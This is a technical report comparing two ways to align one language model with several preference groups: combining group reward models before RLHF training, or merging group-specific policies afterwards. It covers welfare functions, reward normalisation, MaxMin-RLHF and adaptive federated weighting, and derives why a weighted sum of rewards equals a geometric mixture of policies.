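# Combining group reward models before training versus merging group-specific policies

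## Two ways to train one model for several groups

Developers usually finish training a large language model by teaching it which of its possible answers people prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls it the primary strategy of the leading AI companies. Standard RLHF assumes that everyone who gives feedback shares one standard of quality, apart from noise. This assumption fails when a model serves groups that want different things, for instance when some users want a cautious answer to a medical question and others want a blunt one.

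A developer who still wants a single model for everybody must combine the groups' preferences at some point. One option is to learn a scoring function for each group and merge these functions into one objective before training a single model on it. The other is to train a separate model for each group and then merge the models.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability. RLHF starts from a reference policy, written π_ref, which is the model as it stands before preference training. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that only the difference between two scores affects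 the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. Developers take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

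The reward model then guides the training of the policy. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts and the responses that π generates. The second term is the penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) over π's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref would rarely produce. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), instead multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β in that survey lets the policy move further from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and without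 a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Most developers have optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy towards the better ones. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods aim for the same optimum, which is exactly the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(reward/β).

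Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the predicted annotator choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy also stays the same, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

The scale of the reward is also a convention. Halpern and colleagues write the general model with an arbitrary increasing function F in place of σ, where F encodes how noisy the annotators' choices are. Bradley-Terry fixes the size of that noise. If the true noise were twice as large, scores twice as far apart would produce the same choices, so we cannot tell from the data whether preferences are strong but reported erratically or weak but reported consistently. Neither convention does any harm with a single reward, because the constant drops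 out and doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

### The reward route and the policy route

Suppose there are K groups, and every comparison is labelled with its group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "party" for such a group and defines it as a persistent source of preferences, which may be one person or a set of stakeholders with several annotators. Fitting a reward model to group k's comparisons alone gives the group reward model r_k. Putting r_k into the objective above gives group k's regularised value J_k(π), and the policy that maximises J_k is the group policy π_k.

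Group labels are not always available. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the comparisons with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which people belong together and refitting the rewards. The choice of group boundaries matters whether reward models are combined or policies are merged. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that very fine clusters leave too little data for each reward, while coarse ones can hide disagreement inside a group.

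On the reward route, the developer trains K reward models, chooses a rule for combining their scores, such as a weighted sum or the minimum across groups, and runs reinforcement learning once against the combined objective. The result is one ordinary language model. The developer usually holds all the reward models, but in *federated* training each group keeps its own. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tests a version in which a server sends the same sampled responses to all groups at every PPO step, each group returns its scores, and the server combines them before updating the policy.

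The policy route trains K separate policies, one per group, and makes the compromise between groups after training. In *Rewarded soups*, for example, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tune one copy of a shared starting model on each reward, average the copies' parameters with adjustable coefficients, try several settings of the coefficients on validation prompts, and serve the best average as a single model. They wanted to give each user a mixture that suited their preferences, but a developer can use the same procedure to get one compromise model by fixing the coefficients for everyone.

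Besides averaging parameters, the developer can merge group policies by drawing a group at random for each prompt and answering with that group's policy, or by combining the policies' next-token probabilities during generation. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric mixture, which multiplies the group policies together, each raised to the power of its weight. Its derivation requires all the group policies to share the same reference policy and the same β.

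Both routes differ from the default practice of pooling, in which the developer throws all comparisons together and fits one reward model:

| | Reward route | Policy route | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Comparisons with group labels | Comparisons with group labels | Comparisons without labels |
| What the developer trains | K reward models, then one policy | K group policies, with or without explicit reward models | One reward model, then one policy |
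| What the developer stores | One policy, plus the reward models if the weights may change | K group policies | One policy and its reward model |
| What users receive | That policy | One averaged model, or several group policies in combination | That policy |
| Changing the groups' weights | Train the policy again | Merge again | Reweight the data and train everything again |

Pooling also aggregates preferences, since it reduces every disagreement to a single score, but it does so without representing the groups. Conitzer and colleagues call the result intransparent. No later step can give a minority more weight if the system doesn't record what the minority wanted.

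*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses both personalisation, where each cluster of users gets a separate policy, and training a single policy on an aggregate of their rewards. If every user can receive their own cluster's policy, the developer doesn't need to merge anything. The choice between combining reward models and merging policies matters when one model must serve people who disagree.

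### Utilitarian, max-min and Nash welfare

Welfare economics has several standards for judging a compromise between groups. V_k(π) is group k's expected reward under policy π, averaged over all prompts and responses. Zhong and colleagues study three welfare functions, which this report presents with equal weight for every group.

Utilitarian welfare is the average of the groups' values, so a gain for any group counts the same however well off that group already is:

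W_U(π) = (1/K) · (V₁(π) + … + V_K(π))

Max-min, or egalitarian, welfare is the value of the worst-off group:

W_E(π) = min over k of V_k(π)

Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which requires positive values and falls sharply when any one group's value approaches zero:

W_N(π) = (V₁(π) · … · V_K(π))^(1/K)

These formulas leave out the KL penalty. Every group faces the same penalty, so whether the developer subtracts it from each group's value or from the total makes no difference for the first two formulas, but the two choices give different objectives for Nash welfare.

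The undetermined constant and scale now matter. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. Group 1 assigns them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and group 2 assigns 0, ½ and 1. B is the natural compromise, but pooling cannot find it because every pair of answers splits the combined population evenly. Suppose the model must always give the same answer and there is no KL penalty. The table shows which answer each welfare function selects, first with these rewards and then after two changes to group 1's reward model that leave it fitting the group's comparisons equally well. The change that doubles the rewards also assumes twice as much noise.

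| Group 1's rewards | Utilitarian | Max-min | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given: 1, ½, 0 | Tie | B | B |
| All raised by 1: 2, 1½, 1 | Tie | C | C |
| All doubled: 2, 1, 0 | A | B | B |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row. Raising group 1's scores makes group 1 look well off whatever the outcome, so max-min and Nash welfare select group 2's favourite. Doubling group 1's scores makes it look as if group 1 cares more, so utilitarian welfare selects group 1's favourite. Rescaling one group's scores can also change the max-min choice in general, but it doesn't here because of the zeros in this example.

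Developers therefore have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before combining them. Wang and colleagues note that under max-min, a reward model whose scores are lower across the board will largely determine the policy. They list several normalisations in use, such as subtracting the lowest score or dividing by the standard deviation. Park and colleagues favour aggregation rules that satisfy what they call translation independence, but this protects only against adding the same constant to every group's reward, and comparisons don't rule out a different constant for each group. A purely statistical fix probably can't settle the matter, because how much one group's point is worth in another group's points is partly a value judgement, and pairwise comparisons within each group contain no information about it.

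### Attributes in place of people

Much of the relevant research is about training a model for multiple objectives at once, such as being helpful, harmless and humorous, with one reward model per objective. It does not mention groups, but Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, observe that the multi-group problem is a case of the multi-objective one when each reward represents a group. Any theorem about K reward functions holds whatever the functions stand for.

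The experimental results are harder to apply to groups whose preferences conflict. In Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment, the "majority" prefers positive sentiment and the "minority" prefers short responses. Each simulated group is nearly indifferent to what the other wants, so a short, cheerful review satisfies both. There may be no response that satisfies both sides when people disagree about abortion or the tone of a religious joke. The diversity is weaker still in several of the *Rewarded soups* tasks, where the reward models all score whether an answer is adequate and differ in their design and training.

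Xiong and Singh represent real groups more closely by letting each group set its own weights on a set of shared objectives. But their test of the multi-group method still uses harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, and their formulation rules out an important kind of conflict. All groups share one reward function per objective, and no weight can be negative, so two groups can disagree about how much harmlessness matters but not about which of two answers is more harmful.

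Experiments with attribute rewards also have better data than would be available in practice. A developer can generate as many sentiment scores as an experiment needs, whereas a small community may supply a few hundred comparisons from members who disagree. Fairness also loses its usual meaning when the parties are attributes, because a low value for a group of people may be an injustice to them, while a low conciseness score is a product defect. Results on attributes can still show whether a merging method works mechanically, but they are weak evidence about how well it would treat actual communities.

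A developer choosing between the routes first needs to know when they produce the same policy, because in those cases they differ only in practical matters. When they produce different policies, it matters which of the three welfare functions each route can maximise. Real systems also replace exact mixtures of whole-response probabilities with operations on tokens or parameters that need less computation, so the developer needs to know how those approximations fail. Finally, the developer has to consider how much labelled data each group must supply, how many training runs are needed, and how many models must run to answer each question.

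## Combining group rewards before training

The reward-combination method fits a reward model to each group's comparisons, puts the scores on a common scale, combines them into one objective and runs PPO on it. It can combine the scores using fixed weights, a formula such as the minimum of a response's K scores, or weights that change during training when some groups fall behind.

Fitting K separate reward models is the simplest start, but groups can also share most of a model. Park and colleagues use everyone's comparisons to learn one representation of responses, and give each person a few coefficients that weight its features. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) does the same for groups. It freezes the language model, adds a linear layer that all groups share, and puts one output neuron per group on top. A small group then needs only enough comparisons to fit its own few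 coefficients.

### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Suppose group 1's reward model gives almost every response a score between 0 and 1, while group 2's scores run from 2 to 10. A response might score 0.6 with group 1, which is decent for that group, and 3 with group 2, which is poor. The minimum is 0.6, even though the response does worse by group 2's standards. Because the ranges barely overlap, the minimum is almost always group 1's score, so a policy trained on it is optimized almost entirely for group 1.

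One remedy is to subtract each group's lowest score, so that every group's worst response scores zero. This removes the arbitrary constant in each reward model but doesn't change the spread, so group 2's scores now run from 0 to 8 and group 1's from 0 to 1. The lowest score is also hard to estimate. A language model can produce endlessly many responses, so the developer has to take the minimum over a sample, and one garbled response can determine it. Since the arbitrary constant can differ between prompts, the developer should subtract the lowest score separately for each prompt.

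Dividing by the standard deviation gives each group's scores the same spread. Suppose the reference policy's responses average 0.5 for group 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and average 6 for group 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the developer subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the response above scores 0.5 for group 1 and −1.5 for group 2, so the minimum is now the score of group 2, which is doing badly. However, this also makes every group appear to care equally. If a group is nearly indifferent between the responses, the division enlarges its small and mostly random score differences to the same size as another group's strong preferences.

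PPO implementations often standardise the final reward within each batch too. By then the groups' scores have become a single number, so this step can't correct an imbalance between them.

Some methods avoid rescaling by restricting the form of the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that every reward is a linear function of known features with bounded coefficients. This makes scores formally comparable, but only because the assumed form fixes the zero point. Survey data provide a better basis for comparison. If the developer knows how a group's answers to a question are distributed, the reward can measure how closely the model reproduces that distribution, from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means the same thing for every group. However, most requests to a chatbot have no known distribution of answers to match.

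### Fixed weights

With fixed weights, the combined reward for a response is

R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + … + w_K · r_K(x, y)

The weights can be equal, follow population shares or deliberately favour a minority. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. Adding up the groups' scores for each response and then averaging over all responses gives the same result as adding up the groups' average scores, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

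A constant in one group's reward drops out of this objective, so subtracting the minimum has no effect. Spread does matter, because multiplying r_k by ten has the same effect as multiplying w_k by ten. In the example above, group 2's scores vary ten times as much as group 1's, so equal weights on the raw scores would give group 2 ten times the influence. The sum of the weights also matters, because doubling all of them is equivalent to halving β. A fair comparison of two weightings therefore requires keeping the sum fixed. Otherwise, one policy will also be further from the reference model than the other.

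A weighted sum lets one group's gain offset another's loss. With equal weights, a response that scores 3 for one group and −2 for another beats a response that scores 0 for both. Fixed weights also don't adjust if the same group loses on prompt after prompt. Most of the alternatives are designed to limit how far one group's gains can offset another's losses.

### Minimum, maximum and power means

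The developer can replace the sum with a nonlinear formula and apply it to each response separately. PPO needs only one number per response, so the rest of the pipeline doesn't change. If the formula takes the minimum, a response's reward is its score from the group that likes it least, and improving the response for any other group doesn't raise the reward. If it takes the maximum, a response that one group loves gets a high reward, however much the other groups dislike it.

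Power means cover the ground between the two:

M_p = ((r₁^p + … + r_K^p) / K)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of p move it towards the minimum and higher values towards the maximum. The formula needs positive scores, which reward models don't reliably produce. Park and colleagues use a close relative that accepts any score:

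Agg_α = (1/α) · log((exp(α·r₁) + … + exp(α·r_K)) / K)

with the plain average at α = 0. This is the logarithm of a power mean of the exponentiated scores. For two people with scores of 0 and 2, it gives:

| α | −∞ (minimum) | −5 | −1 | 0 (average) | 1 | +∞ (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.43 | 2 |

Park and colleagues choose this family because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. Raising someone's score never lowers the result (monotonicity), swapping people's names changes nothing (symmetry), and small changes in scores cause small changes in the result (continuity). People who are indifferent between two options don't affect which option ranks higher (independence of unconcerned agents). The fifth axiom is the translation independence mentioned earlier. Under the sixth, the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving reward from a better-off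 person to a worse-off one should not make the outcome worse. On its usual reading, that principle rules out positive values of α, because at α = 1 the scores 0 and 2 combine to 1.43, while 1 and 1 combine to only 1. A developer who cares about the worst-off should therefore keep α at or below zero.

Their main theorem on aggregation bounds how far a policy learned from estimated rewards falls short of the best possible policy, measured by the true combined reward. The algorithm fits everyone's rewards jointly, finds a range of reward functions that the data can't exclude, and looks for the policy that does best against the least favourable functions in that range. The shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons per person, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can beat that rate in general. Recruiting more people improves only the shared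 representation. The guarantee also covers only the combined score, so a policy can meet it while serving some individual badly, if the chosen α allows it.

Park and colleagues explain that Zhong and colleagues' utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives are independent of scale but not of translation, while their own family of rules is independent of translation but not of scale. The Nash objective can have both properties if it multiplies each group's gain over its lowest reward instead of the raw rewards. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, this keeps the Nash choice at B when all of group 1's scores rise by 1. Doubling group 1's scores doubles the product for every answer, so the ranking stays the same. Rankings by the average or the minimum can change when only one group's scores are rescaled. However, this version of the Nash objective depends on each group's lowest reward,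 which a garbled sample can distort.

Zhong and colleagues also analyse an approach without reward functions. The goal is to find a von Neumann winner, a policy that has at least a 50% chance of being preferred to any other policy. This approach doesn't need a common scale because it never compares one group's scores with another's.

Training on the minimum group reward for each response can fail to maximize the lowest group average. Suppose answer A scores 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, answer B scores the reverse, and answer C scores 0.3 for both. The per-response minimum is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C, so without a KL penalty the policy always answers C. A policy that alternates between A and B would give each group an average of 0.5. To find that policy, training has to track each group's average reward across many responses.

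### MaxMin-RLHF and its successors

In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which became a standard point of comparison for later work. It aims for the policy with the highest value of

min over k of E[r_k(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The minimum here is over the groups' average rewards. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit one reward model per group, inferring the groups from the comparisons if there are no labels.
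2. Estimate every group's average reward under the current policy.
3. Update the policy with PPO, using only the reward model of the group with the lowest average.
4. Return to step 2 and choose the worst-off group again.

This is equivalent to a weighted sum in which one group has a weight of 1 and all others have 0, except that the weights can change at every step. When the worst-off group catches up, another takes its place. Like the per-response minimum, this method needs rewards on a common scale, or step 3 may select the same group every time.

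The larger of the two experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators. It followed different preference prompts for different simulated users, in three pairs of groups labelled P1, P2 and P3. The comparison was with pooled RLHF, trained on data in which the majority outnumbered the minority by up to ten to one. Pooling failed at the first stage: on P1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size and 42% of the time at ten to one, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 50 prompts against those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. The win rates, in per cent, are for the majority and then the minority:

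| Groups | Pooled, 10:1 | Pooled, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| P2 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| P3 | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report that win rates rose by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups. These are relative changes. The 33% matches P1 at a ratio of ten to one, where the minority's win rate rose from 45.1% to 60.0%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The average of the two groups' win rates rose by 17% in P1 at that ratio, but by only 11% in P2 and 12% in P3. The majorities' largest loss against any of the pooled models was about one point.

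The comparison probably overstates the benefit of MaxMin. Chakraborty and colleagues describe splitting users evenly to fit the two MaxMin reward models, and they list one MaxMin result per pair. The ten-to-one columns therefore seem to compare a fairer objective on balanced data with pooling on skewed data. The minorities gained 8, 2 and 3 points over pooling on balanced data, and with 50 test prompts the two smaller gains could easily be noise.

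Mukherjee and colleagues repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment with smaller minorities, varying the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF needed a share of about 20% before the two groups came close to parity. A reward model fitted to only a handful of comparisons is unreliable, and giving it full control of the policy at step 3 doesn't make it more reliable.

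Their own method keeps the max-min objective but trains the reward models with the shared layer described earlier. In a second film-review test, with GPT-2 as the policy and a minority share of 1%, the minority's mean score was 0.69 with the shared layer, 0.59 with MaxMin-RLHF, and 0.81 with a policy trained on the true rewards. The minority wanted a mixture of short and positive reviews and the majority wanted short ones, so the layer could learn their shared preference for short reviews.

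They also ran a test on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The majority mostly wanted brief solutions, and the minority mostly wanted solutions built around guiding questions. With a 5% minority, the shared layer raised the minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher than the shared layer when the minority was 15% (0.32 against 0.28) and 20% (0.30 against 0.27). Sharing seems to help a group that has little data of its own and to hold back one that has enough. These groups, too, are combinations of measurable attributes, not communities of people.

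### Adaptive weights on survey data

Two studies by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki represent real groups more closely because their preference data start from opinion surveys. Both use the federated training described earlier, in which each group keeps its own reward model and sends only scores to the server. A small model called PluralLLM uses some of a group's survey answers to predict how its members would split on a new question, and this prediction becomes the group's target. The policy either assigns a probability to every answer option or ranks the options, and each group's reward measures how well the output matches that group's target.

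The studies propose an adaptive rule as an alternative to the minimum and the average. It keeps a running record h_k of each group's past reward and turns it into a weight:

a_k = exp((1 − h_k)/0.1) / Σ_j exp((1 − h_j)/0.1)

Groups with a poor record get larger weights, and no weight falls to zero. With two groups whose records are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The combined reward is log((1/K) · Σ_k exp(a_k · r_k)). If both groups' current scores equal their records, a small increase in the weaker group's score raises the combined reward about 3.7 times as much as the same increase in the stronger group's. The formula looks like Park and colleagues', but its coefficients are positive, which by itself slightly favours high scores, so only the weights protect weaker groups.

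The rule also uses a fairness index, which equals 1 when all groups give a response the same reward and falls as their rewards spread out. When the index is above a threshold, the server switches back to the plain average.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, from December 2025, compares the adaptive rule with the minimum, the maximum and the average. The model is Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, and the groups are the countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, with 2,554 questions on politics, religion, media and similar subjects. The ranking task gives the clearest comparison. Its Borda score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for placing the top options correctly. Training on that score produced these results:

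| Borda score | Before PPO | Minimum | Maximum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over countries | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Worst-served country | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The average score across countries and the score for the worst-served country both improved under every rule. The adaptive rule had the highest average across countries. The plain average did best for the worst-served country, and the minimum, which is meant to protect that country, did worst for it. The study's discussion gives the adaptive rule's worst-country score as about 0.61, but in the results table 0.61 is that rule's average across countries. The study doesn't report scores for individual countries, so readers can't tell which ones gained more.

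The four rules differed even less on the probability task. When the reward was cosine similarity between the model's probabilities and the country's, all four ended at the same average distance from the targets, to two decimals. The adaptive rule would have started with the plain average and may never have switched, because the model's fairness index on that reward was already 0.97 before PPO began, above the rule's threshold of 0.9. Two of the other rewards in that task, Wasserstein distance and KL divergence, appear in the study's formulas as distances, where lower is better. Taking the minimum of a distance selects the best-served group, so those results are not reliable evidence about protecting the worst-served group.

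Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, published in April, repaired several of these problems. They raised the threshold to 0.99, turned every distance into a score where higher is better, and added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They also added OpinionQA, a survey dataset in which the groups are demographic groups in the United States. They dropped the maximum. The table gives Borda scores on the ranking task, with the mean over groups first and the worst-served group second:

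| Groups and model | Before PPO | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
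| US groups, Llama | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst-served group by up to 28% over the plain average, which matches the increase from 0.359 to 0.461 in the first row. With the same model, the gain for US groups is 2%. APPA leads in both columns for countries on all three models. For US groups on Llama and Qwen, the minimum gives the worst-served group a higher score than APPA does, but the mean is lower.

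Training itself left some groups worse off. With Llama and the plain average, the mean over countries rose from 0.461 to 0.526 while the lowest country score fell from 0.450 to 0.417. A fixed weighting permits this because gains for some countries can offset losses for others. Among US groups, the lowest score fell under all three rules on both Gemma and Qwen. The drop was only 0.002 to 0.009 in every case except Qwen with the plain average.

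On the probability task, APPA had the highest mean and the highest worst-group score for countries on all three models. With Gemma, the lowest country score was 0.843 under APPA, 0.812 under the average and 0.808 under the minimum. APPA also led for US groups on Gemma and Llama, but on Qwen the minimum had a higher mean than APPA (0.823 versus 0.780). Srewa and colleagues suggest that adaptive weights can't steer the smallest model because it responds too weakly to the reward.

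They give separate results for eight countries: Nigeria, Argentina, Egypt, Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and India. With Gemma, all eight gained 0.19 to 0.21 over the untrained model and finished at 0.88 or 0.89. They also give results for eight US groups: Protestants, conservatives, men, people earning over $100,000, Southerners, white people, people who did not finish high school, and Republicans. These gained 0.14 to 0.16 with the same model, and men had the lowest final score, 0.88. All sixteen finished above the overall means, which were 0.861 for countries and 0.872 for US groups. The sixteen do not include the worst-served groups, which scored 0.843 and 0.842 and which the study does not name.

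The minimum often fails the group it should help, probably in part because the server takes the minimum for each answer separately. It trains on one group's score for one answer and another group's for the next, discarding all the other scores. This is a different goal from raising the lowest group average, which is what MaxMin-RLHF aims to do, but neither federated study tested that method. Nor did they try Park and colleagues' formula with a moderately negative α, which gives a fixed compromise between the average and the minimum. That might have done as well as adaptive weights, so the results don't show that weights need to adapt.

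Two features of the set-up limit how far the results generalise. PluralLLM's predictions are used both to train the policy and to evaluate it, so if they are wrong about a country, the policy learns the error and still scores well. Also, a model that outputs probabilities for fixed options can get partial credit from every group by choosing intermediate probabilities, which is harder to do in free text. According to the December study, the Pew data may also make agreement between groups relatively easy.

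### What a change of weights requires

A developer who changes a fixed weight, replaces the average with the minimum, or picks another value of α can reuse the reward models but must run PPO again. Changing how the rewards are scaled also requires a new run, unless the developer only adds constants to rewards combined in a fixed weighted sum. In federated training, every group must also be available to score new samples throughout the new run.

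When one group provides new data, the developer refits that group's reward model, recalculates its scale and retrains the policy. If the groups share a representation, the developer may also need to update it, which changes every group's scores. If the groups came from clustering, new annotators can shift the boundaries between them.

Adaptive methods set the group weights by a rule, so a developer who wants to favour one group more has to change the rule and train again. Reusing the final weights from a run as fixed weights would not solve this. In MaxMin-RLHF, for example, they are 1 for one group and 0 for the rest, so training on them would serve only that group. Finding a good compromise by combining rewards before training therefore takes a lot of compute. Srewa and colleagues note that Park and colleagues set α by hand and tried five values on a summarisation task, and each new value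 requires another round of policy training.

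## Why a weighted sum of rewards equals a geometric mixture of policies

When the combined reward is a weighted sum of the group rewards, the policy that maximizes PPO's objective is a geometric mixture of the group policies with the same weights. A developer who already has the group policies can therefore sometimes change the weights without another PPO run. The short proof relies on conditions that real training meets only approximately.

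### The best policy for one group

Consider a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Group k's regularised value is

J_k(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r_k(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The reward r_k(y) equals β · log(exp(r_k(y)/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J_k(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r_k(y)/β)] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets don't add up to one. Call their sum Z_k. Dividing the terms by Z_k turns them into a policy,

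π_k(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_k(y)/β) / Z_k

and the regularised value becomes

J_k(π) = β · log Z_k − β · KL(π ‖ π_k)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π_k and negative otherwise, so π_k is the only optimum. Its value to group k is β · log Z_k. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model during generation, derives the same formula for π_k using a Lagrange multiplier.

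Suppose a user asks a medical question and the model can give a cautious answer, a blunt one, or a balanced one that is frank but adds a warning. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.25. Group 1 likes caution and group 2 likes bluntness, but both rate the balanced answer fairly highly. For group 1, exp(r/β) is about 2,981 for the cautious answer, 1 for the blunt one and 403 for the balanced one. Dividing each value by their total gives group 1's policy.

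| | Cautious | Blunt | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's reward | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Group 2's reward | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Group 1's policy | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
| Group 2's policy | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Geometric mixture, equal weights | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 |

The entries of 0.000 are really about 0.0003. It matters that they are not zero.

### From group policies to the compromise

Now let the reward be Σ w_k · r_k, with weights that sum to one. The formula for a single reward applies to this sum as well, so the best policy is proportional to

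π_ref(y) · exp(Σ_k w_k · r_k(y)/β)

Because the weights sum to one, π_ref(y) is the product of its own powers π_ref(y)^(w_k). Each of these powers can pair with its group's exponential:

Π_k [π_ref(y) · exp(r_k(y)/β)]^(w_k)

The term in brackets is Z_k · π_k(y). Z_k is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is the geometric mixture:

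π*(y) ∝ Π_k π_k(y)^(w_k)

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives this equivalence as one case of a more general rule, and Wang and colleagues prove it for the KL penalty alone.

In the example, the equal-weight mixture takes the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities. This gives 0.016 each for the cautious and blunt answers and 0.119 for the balanced one. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the last row of the table. The average rewards are 1, 1 and 1.5. Dividing them by β and exponentiating gives values in the ratio 55 to 55 to 403, which rescale to the same probabilities. Each group's expected reward with this policy is 1.39.

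The mixture gives the balanced answer 79% of the time, even though neither group policy gives it more than 12% of the time. Multiplication heavily penalises any response that at least one group policy makes very unlikely, and the balanced answer is the only response that neither policy makes very unlikely.

### Regret as a distance between policies

Group k's own policy is worth β · log Z_k to it, and any other policy π is worth β · KL(π ‖ π_k) less. The regret of group k is therefore

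β · KL(π ‖ π_k)

A developer can compute this from the two policies alone, without the reward model. Writing out the weighted sum of the groups' regrets and collecting the logarithms gives

Σ_k w_k · β · KL(π ‖ π_k) = β · KL(π ‖ π*) − β · log S, where S = Σ_y Π_k π_k(y)^(w_k)

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the weighted regret is lowest when π is the geometric mixture π*. The remaining regret, −β · log S, comes from using one policy for every group, and it is zero only if the group policies are identical. In the example, S is 0.151, which leaves a regret of 0.47 for each group.

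| Policy | Expected reward, groups 1 / 2 | KL penalty | Regret, groups 1 / 2 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's policy | 1.94 / 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 / 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Reference policy | 1.17 / 1.17 | 0 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Always the balanced answer | 1.50 / 1.50 | 0.27 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Geometric mixture | 1.39 / 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.47 |

Always giving the balanced answer earns both groups more reward than the mixture does, but the extra KL penalty outweighs the gain. Using group 1's policy for everyone is worse on average than doing no preference training.

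Wang and colleagues build the same quantity into the rewards by subtracting β · log Z_k from group k's rewards. Each group's best attainable regularised value is then zero, and its value under any other policy is the negative of its regret. The subtraction has no effect when the group weights are fixed, but it can change which group is worst off under max-min.

### What the group policies must have in common

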